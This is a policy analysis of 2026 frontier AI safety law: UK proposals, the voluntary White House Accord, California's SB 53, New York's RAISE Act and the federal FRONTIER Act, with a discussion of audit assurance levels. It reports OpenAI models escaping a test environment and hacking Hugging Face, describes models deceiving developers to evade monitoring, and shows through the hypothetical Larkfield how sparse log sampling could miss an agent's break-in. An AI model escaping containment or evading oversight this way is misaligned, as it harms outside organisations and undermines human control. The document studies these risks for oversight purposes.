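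Pressure for legislation grew during the autumn. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. That month, a government spokesperson said ministers should not assume the existing framework would always be sufficient. But Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

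A week later, the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it more broadly. She says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. She also says that if an energy company used a model, the model's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier. If she is right, the amendment would extend a sector law to the developers of the models used in that sector.

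Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and cannot risk delaying them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The figures show that the risk of delay is real, but not that duties on frontier developers cause it. Britain had no statute imposing such duties, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its 7%.

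In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further than the government. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including inadequate liability and no mandatory incident reporting. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. It also wants Parliament to make it a crime to misuse models for harm, so it treats rules on use as part of the solution.

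The government had not adopted that plan by early December. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had not yet passed. Burnham also warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. Howard had argued in 2023 that "we have time", citing two forecasters who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. Burnham's warning makes waiting harder to defend because he based it on conversations with AISI and the heads of AI laboratories, though it is not a measurement.

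### The White House Accord

The United States government has chosen to make AI companies' duties voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release (PPC Land, 2026, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told Gold and Talcott that he wanted "tremendous self-regulation" (2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). The vice president said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

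Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of control. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates.

| Layer | Task | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from accessing systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
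| **Internal team** | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| **External auditor** | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| **Independent board committee** | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

People who agree with Howard have little reason to like this arrangement. The first layer requires developers to monitor models during training, which makes sense only if some of the risk arises there. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Howard had approvingly quoted Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who compared AI executives writing their own rules to banks deciding for themselves how to prevent money laundering.

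The best argument for the accord is that it is already in place. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, incident reports or evaluations before release, but none has become law. Meanwhile, six large developers and suppliers have promised to hire auditors within weeks. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the December meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. The dates make it possible to see who has kept a promise, and the accord's measures could still be turned into law later.

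The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short. A signatory that does nothing by 31 December would face no fine under the accord and no order to stop training or withdraw a model. It might face bad publicity, pressure from the White House or a stronger push for legislation in Congress. State laws would still apply, such as California's requirement that large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

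Existing law would matter more if the company lied. A developer that announced an auditor it had never hired could face a claim for deceiving its customers or investors, though it probably would not if it openly missed the date for hiring one. Suppose instead that a developer hired an auditor in December, received a damning report and passed it to the board committee in January. It would have met both dates, and none of the four layers would require it to show the report to the public or the government.

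## The case for disclosure first

A developer that signs the White House accord can keep a damning auditor's report to itself. People who favour disclosure first would change that with a law that makes developers publish how they manage severe risks and report what goes wrong. They would put off most decisions about which safeguards to require until there is more evidence. California adopted this approach in 2025, and New York has copied much of it.

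### The evidence dilemma

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits, build an emergency "kill switch" and face clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then set up a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of the bill, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and summed up its principles as "trust but verify".

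The group was trying to solve what it called an evidence dilemma. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to applying the California approach, explains that because AI changes so quickly, early rules may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

A duty to disclose is useful whichever safeguards turn out to work, and it is easier to repeal than a licensing system. Suppose that in 2024 a legislature had required every developer to filter its chatbot's answers for weapons instructions. The filter would have done little to stop AI agents from escaping test environments and breaking into other companies' systems, which was much of the concern by 2026. Developers would still have had to maintain it, and inspectors would have spent their time checking it. A legislature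 that did nothing would have avoided that waste, but it would not have learned which safeguards companies use or how they fail.

Under a "trust but verify" approach, the government lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the technical expertise, but requires them to publish the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes disclosure as a way to gather the information that later policy will need.

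The working group's own report shows why such information matters. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* says the group cited Anthropic's statement that its Claude 4 models might be capable of helping terrorists make biological weapons. Anthropic chose to publish that warning, and another company could have kept a similar finding out of the debate. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* reports that the group also found much of the industry's transparency to be performative, with "systemic opacity in key areas". This supports making disclosure compulsory, though a legal duty can also produce performative documents.

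Several people behind the Carnegie guide have close ties to the system it describes. Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 working group, contributed to the guide and now works at Anthropic. Another contributor has joined the California agency that receives developers' reports. They know the subject well, but the guide is meant to help the approach succeed, so it is less useful as an independent test of whether the approach is right.

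### What developers must publish

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including:

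- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow
- the use of outside assessors
- the protection of unreleased model weights against theft
- the response to critical safety incidents
- the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The developer may redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

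The duty to comply makes a previously voluntary promise legally binding, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if the developer breaks it. But the statute does not set any thresholds or choose any safeguards. The developer must explain its approach to using outside assessors, but it does not have to hire any.

Every frontier developer must publish a second document, the transparency report, by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must list basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include all this in its system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model. The law does not specify how detailed the summaries must be, so readers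 may learn the conclusion of a test but not how the company ran it.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

### What only the state receives

The duty to produce a transparency report begins when third parties get access to a model, so a model used only internally needs none. Instead, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), California's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to the agency.

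Only officials who need the information may read these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under California's Public Records Act. OES must report to the legislature and governor each year on incidents, but the law does not require a similar report on internal use. The public may therefore never learn how many summaries arrived or what they contained.

Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports, but OES has to review only those from developers. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that the act does not define "discover". A company might argue that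 the 15 days begin when its investigators confirm what happened, perhaps weeks after an engineer first noticed something strange.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single event. The fourth category, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

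The hospital tool that omits a patient's allergy would fall outside all four categories, even if the patient died. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about extreme risks, and it leaves ordinary faults to liability and medical safety laws.

Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. It can send individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or relevant state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

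### Protection for employees who report dangers

A company can leave an embarrassing fact out of its documents, so SB 53 also protects some of the employees who might know about it. These "covered employees" are staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

Suppose an engineer who runs safety tests discovers that her employer skipped a test it had promised in its framework. She may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish her for reporting or use a contract to stop her.

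If the company dismisses her and she sues, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and award her legal fees if she wins.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give employees who use it monthly updates on any investigation, and share their reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused. The Attorney General's office must produce an annual anonymised public report on the disclosures it reviews, also starting in January 2027.

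SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover a product designer who overhears that the company skipped the test, so she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also does not cover a contractor, or the engineer if she takes her story to a newspaper. An expert panel advising Newsom recommended in November 2026 that the state protect contractors and former employees too, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers often use outside testers, so excluding contractors leaves out some of the people most likely to notice a false claim.

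### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. Her amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53 but left some differences (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the result as an alternative to a patchwork of conflicting state rules.

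| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Safety framework and transparency reports** | Published by the developer | Published by the developer |
| **Usual deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Who receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
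| **Whistleblower protection** | Special rules for safety staff | None in the act; general labour law applies |

For an incident that both laws cover, New York should receive a report up to twelve days before California's deadline, so the shorter period is likely to become the practical standard for companies that operate in both states. New York's law also creates an office for this work within a department that already supervises banks and insurers. According to KPMG, large developers must pay a share of the state's costs of administering the law. This money may help New York hire people who can understand the reports.

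### The first year of SB 53

California's official figures are not due until January 2027, so nobody outside the state government can yet say how many incidents developers reported in the first year. There is also no official count of safety frameworks, because developers post them on their own websites and the act does not create a public register.

The reporting system was not ready when the law took effect, so early in 2026 developers had to use contact details on the Cal OES website. The agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page now links to a secure portal where developers can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the public can report incidents.

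The best-known gap concerns the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original one. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

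In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack. He alleged that the true extent of its violations was unknown "due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta's allegation is unproven, but he is the official who enforces SB 53, and he was complaining about missing information more than ten months after the law took effect.

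Ziosi and colleagues list three tasks for California: strengthening the organisations that evaluate models, making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They also treat some basic questions as undecided, including how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by importance.

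Newsom's panel went further, recommending wider protection for whistleblowers, reporting of more kinds of incident, and a reporting deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. It would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the panel wants the state to set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, which would take California well beyond disclosure.

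Supporters of disclosure can argue that the policy is developing as it should, because California began with modest duties, found specific weaknesses within a year and can now correct them. But much of the public evidence came from outside the law's reporting system. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face hack although SB 53 did not require a report, and a less forthcoming company could have said nothing to the state. Better evidence for the policy would be a case in which a framework or confidential report led officials to find a danger they would otherwise have missed. So much of the material is secret that such a case might have happened without the public hearing of it.

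### Who sets the standard, and who reads the documents

Critics most often object that SB 53 lets developers write the rules they must follow. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "a very light-touch approach". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", but that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

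Supporters reply that the state would otherwise have had to choose a standard before anyone knew which one worked. Once several companies have published frameworks, researchers can compare them and legislators can turn the best practices into minimum requirements. This plan is reasonable if somebody makes the comparison and legislators act on it. Meanwhile, the law gives companies a reason to promise less, since a developer risks a penalty for breaking an ambitious promise but not for keeping a modest one. The duty to justify changes makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its framework, but doesn't stop the company from doing so.

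Vague promises are a related problem. One framework might commit the developer to running twelve named tests before every release and forbid release if the model fails any of them. Another might promise "appropriate evaluations" and "proportionate safeguards". If the first developer runs only eleven tests, its own records prove the breach. The second would probably have to do no testing at all to clearly break its promise.

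The Attorney General could answer that the second document does not describe the company's thresholds and so never met the statute's requirements. That argument might work against an empty framework, but it is weaker against a merely cautious one, because the law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject without specifying how precise it must be. The ban on misleading statements helps only if the company gives a false impression of what it does. Clearer minimum requirements for frameworks would solve more of this problem than larger penalties would, and the state could introduce them without deciding how safe every model must be.

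Published documents also change little if nobody with the right expertise reads them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California's "trust but verify" approach is therefore less developed on verification. In September 2026 California passed laws to register and certify AI auditors, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that these laws do not require developers to get an audit.

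A published document can have an effect even if few people read it. One researcher who notices that a company has dropped a test can alert journalists, large customers and the Attorney General, and a company that expects this may be more careful. But an outside reader can find contradictions only in what the company has published. If the company misreads its results in good faith and states in a transparency report that a model passed every test, outside readers will not discover the error, and the ban on false statements will not bring it to light. A covered employee might expose the mistake if she knows about it and is willing to report it.

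A final objection concerns how long disclosure should come first. The California working group warned that the opportunity to establish effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely", and Ziosi and colleagues agree that SB 53 should not be the final step. Yet the act's only regular review, by the state's Department of Technology, covers how the act defines the models and developers it applies to. The review does not cover whether the evidence has become strong enough to require particular safeguards, or what evidence would be enough. Without such a test, a company that opposes a proposed rule can always argue that the state should collect another year of reports first.

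## The case for independent audits

Readers of a published safety framework can compare its statements with one another but cannot check them against the company's records. Supporters of independent audits want experts to do this checking, with confidential access to the records, and publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues set out the argument in January 2026. Illinois has since made an annual audit a legal requirement, and a bill in Congress would add a check on whether a developer's measures are good enough.

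### Secrets that someone should still check

The case for independent audits begins with information that developers are right to keep secret. Publishing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help people misuse the model, and describing how a company stores its model weights would help thieves. Other facts could be published but would mean little to most readers. If a company reported that its model failed a cyberattack test, for example, an expert would ask how long the testers tried, which tools they gave the model and whether they tested the version that customers use.

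Brundage and colleagues add that the public has good reason to doubt companies that check their own work, given how this has turned out in other industries. They also think it unwise to rely entirely on governments, which may lack technical expertise and move too slowly. That leaves private auditors, either commercial or non-profit. Companies are already familiar with giving outsiders confidential access, since they show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their networks.

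The comparison with finance works well for access but less well for standards. Financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules that took decades to develop, while AI auditors have little comparable guidance. The paper lists the risk that audits become a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems. It proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw auditors' accreditation. Until such standards exist, auditors will be more reliable at establishing facts, such as whether a company ran a test, than at judging whether passing the test makes a model safe.

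The argument from secrecy can also be taken too far. A company may call a result confidential because it is embarrassing, and having an auditor gives it an excuse to publish less. Audits are easiest to defend for information that remains secret after a disclosure law has made companies publish everything they safely can.

Private auditors may also be too few. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants mandatory government reviews, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. His objection about clearances is hard to answer where a test depends on classified knowledge of weapons, but limited capacity is a problem for governments too, since they recruit from the same small group of specialists.

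### Why the auditor looks beyond the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component carefully and then draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. They argue that risk comes from how a company's digital systems, computing hardware and management work together, and that it can arise even if no customer uses the model.

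In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. An auditor who examined only the product on sale would have had no reason to look at that environment. An auditor of the company could have asked who had approved the test, how the engineers had isolated it from the internet and who was monitoring it, but might still have missed the weakness.

The audits proposed in the paper would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm. This scope is much wider than the catastrophic risks that American frontier laws address. It would also make audits expensive, because few people know enough to audit for both biological weapons and compulsive chatbot use. According to the paper, audit firms would probably subcontract or work in consortia.

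### The four assurance levels

An audit report is of little use unless its readers know how thorough the audit was. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The auditor assumes less and examines more of the company as the level rises.

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, claims that its chatbot refuses to help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. It also claims to monitor every AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) working inside the company.

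AAL-1 matches the best current practice. An auditor at this level could send the chatbot thousands of dangerous requests and read Larkfield's description of its safeguards. The auditor would have to trust that the chatbot being tested is the one customers get, and could say very little about the agents inside the company.

At AAL-2, the auditor gets more confidential information, and its conclusions depend less on the company's word. The auditor could read the monitoring records, interview the engineers and ask why an agent mentioned in an interview is missing from the records. The auditor would still have to trust that Larkfield had not deleted anything from the records.

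At AAL-3, the auditor assumes even less and covers all relevant systems, processes and risks. For Larkfield, that could mean comparing the list of agents with an independent record of what the company's chips were doing. An agent missing from the list would then show up as unexplained computing work.

At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Larkfield could not pass the audit by forging its records or by running a secret model in an undisclosed data centre.

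Brundage and colleagues regard the upper two levels as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. In the example, an auditor can use a record to confirm that a test took place, but not to rule out that someone ran another test and erased the result. Ruling that out takes evidence that the company does not control, probably from the hardware, and access to secrets that a developer would be reluctant to show anyone. The paper suggests research into tools such as AI systems that analyse material too sensitive for the auditor to read directly, followed by trials at the leading companies.

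For now, it recommends that all frontier developers start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies soon move up to AAL-2. Audits at these levels are good at exposing carelessness and exaggeration. They offer less protection against a company that tries to deceive its auditor, so a clean report at AAL-2 does not prove that the company was honest.

### How long a finding stays true

At every level of audit, a developer may change the model, the surrounding software or the safeguards before the auditor has finished, and more thorough audits take longer. The paper warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state the conditions on which it depends and expire automatically when they change. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated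 checks for whatever changes daily.

Placing evaluators inside the company is another way to keep up. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed third-party evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. If engineers switched off a safeguard, an embedded evaluator could find out that week rather than at the next annual audit. But an evaluator who works beside the engineers every day may come to see problems as they do.

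Both pledges are voluntary. The two companies have since promised under the White House accord to hire an external auditor, but this would not necessarily fulfil the pledges, because the auditor might visit only once a year.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further than California or New York by requiring annual audits from 2028 under its frontier safety law, SB 315. The delay gives audit firms time to recruit and developers time to put their records in order, but nobody can yet judge the law by its results.

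California began with laws about auditors. AB 1405, passed in September 2026, covers their registration, and SB 813 covers the voluntary designation of independent verification organisations (IVOs). The laws may help a bank or an insurer tell qualified auditors from unqualified ones, which matters because the trade is new and anyone can claim to practise it. But a developer with something to hide can still decline to hire an auditor.

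Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of the same month told state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. An order to agencies does not by itself make private companies hire auditors, but a state can press them to do so as a customer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits a condition of buying frontier AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

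### The federal FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill's text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license IVOs.

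Like California's law, the bill would require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the frameworks would cover much the same subjects. Unlike California, the federal government would also set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. That could address the vague promises that make California's law hard to enforce. How well it worked would depend on the Under Secretary, because the bill lists the subjects the requirements must cover but not how strict they must be.

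The bill then provides for two outside checks. Large developers would need the first, and only the very largest would need both.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Has the developer substantially followed its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
| **Who answers it** | A competent third party, with no licence needed | An IVO licensed by the Under Secretary |
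| **How often** | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| **Who receives the report first** | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously |
| **What the public sees** | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| **When the duty begins** | One year after enactment | One year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on the work |

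(A company that grows into either category later would have 90 days to comply, if that date comes after the one in the table.)

Unlike a signatory of the White House accord, a developer under this bill would have to publish its reports. It could redact trade secrets and security details if it justified the redactions. Auditors and IVOs would be entitled to access the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The developer could require auditors to read the most sensitive documents on its premises without taking notes, which would protect secrets but make it harder to check the auditors' work afterwards.

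To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit its tests and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so it would have a strong reason to document any problems it found.

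Lawsuits would put little additional pressure on IVOs. The bill protects licensed IVOs from claims over catastrophic harm unless an injured person, or the family of someone who died, proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might apply for a licence without this protection, because one disaster could bankrupt any firm that had assessed the model. But the protection also means that a merely careless IVO risks little beyond losing its licence.

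Fathom, an organisation that welcomed the bill, describes the aim as a competitive marketplace of verifiers. That marketplace might take a while to appear. If the first capable IVO received its licence two years after enactment, the adequacy duty would begin a year later. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

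### Larkfield passes one check and fails the other

Suppose Larkfield is big enough to need both checks. In a framework that meets the federal minimum, it promises to ask each model 200 questions about making pathogens before release, and to hold back any model that answers more than 150 at expert level. It also promises to log everything its internal agents do and to have an employee read a random 1% of the log every month.

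The auditor arrives in March. Larkfield tested all four models it released during the year, and the best of them answered 120 questions at expert level. The logs exist, and the employee carried out all twelve monthly reviews. The auditor correctly reports that Larkfield has substantially complied with its framework.

The IVO reads the same records and assesses whether the promises are adequate. Its biologists conclude that a model with 120 expert answers could already help a trained chemist past the hardest steps, so the limit of 150 is too high. The monitoring is worse, because if an agent broke into another company's network in a single logged action, that action would have only a 1% chance of being in the sample. Even if it were sampled, the employee would see it about two weeks late on average. The IVO reports a material weakness and recommends a limit of 100 and automatic monitoring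 of every action.

Neither assessor has made a mistake, and their findings could also be reversed. If Larkfield had promised daily reviews and missed ten of them, the auditor would have to report the deviation, while the IVO might find that 355 reviews a year were plenty. An adequacy assessment removes much of the incentive to promise little, because a promise that is too modest counts against the company.

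Larkfield now has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do. Larkfield agrees to the lower limit but rejects full monitoring as too expensive. The IVO must give its opinion on that plan within seven days, and it calls the plan inadequate. The opinion goes to the Under Secretary in a report due 30 days after Larkfield received the assessment. Larkfield must also publish a summary of the assessment and a redacted copy by that date.

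The bill is least clear about what happens after an IVO recommends corrections. Larkfield would break the law if it refused to hire an IVO, denied it access, missed the deadlines or misdescribed the findings. But the section on IVOs doesn't plainly require a developer to make the recommended corrections. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase may refer to IVOs, since only they hold licences. Larkfield could face further assessments and bad publicity and still keep its monthly 1% review. If the sponsors want to require adequacy, they should say so in the bill.

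### The 72-hour referral and emergency orders

The bill is clearer about immediate danger. If an IVO decides that a model's safeguards are failing in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes that decision, so the deadline does not limit how long the IVO can investigate first. Developers must separately report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. That wording leaves less room for delay than California's undefined word "discover".

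The IVO cannot stop anything itself. The Secretary can, with or without a referral, by suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. The procedure has two stages:

- A provisional order normally follows notice and a chance to fix the problem, although the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too close. It lasts up to 45 days in most cases. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
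- A final order needs a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so Larkfield could not avoid the order by renaming a fine-tuned copy. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before a final order, it could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds.

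These orders would also be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers against improvised bans and political pressure, but it gives all of that power to one cabinet member. If the Secretary ignored a well-founded referral, no other federal official could act on the same ground, and the bill sets no deadline for answering an IVO. Congress would receive copies of the orders, but the bill does not require anyone to tell it about referrals that did not result in an order.

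### Which state laws would survive

The bill's last section would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting concerning catastrophic risk. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names three existing laws as targets of this preemption: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their general laws and their rules on the use of AI, the protection of children and their own purchases.

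This is narrower than the sponsors' first attempt. Their June draft would have frozen state laws on model development for three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to get courts to strike down state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

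The July version won over some critics. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge now backs the bill because the narrower clause answered its main concern. Carson's organisation, ARI, still objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations.

At a debate in Washington on 1 December, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The July text should worry him more because, although its preemption covers fewer subjects, it has no three-year limit and would last until Congress repealed it.

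The July wording has two further problems. The bill would give developers a year to publish their frameworks but sets no later date for preemption. If it became law on 1 March 2027, California might lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework duty that day, while the federal duty would not begin until March 2028. The ban on state rules also protects developers of every size, although the federal duties apply only to frontier developers. A state could not use a law aimed at developers to demand catastrophic-risk information about a smaller but unusually dangerous model, and the federal act would not require that information either.

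Supporters of preemption want one set of rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, told the Washington debate that inconsistent requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses. That argument is weak here because the bill would impose duties only on companies that can afford to train models with more than 10^26 FLOP.

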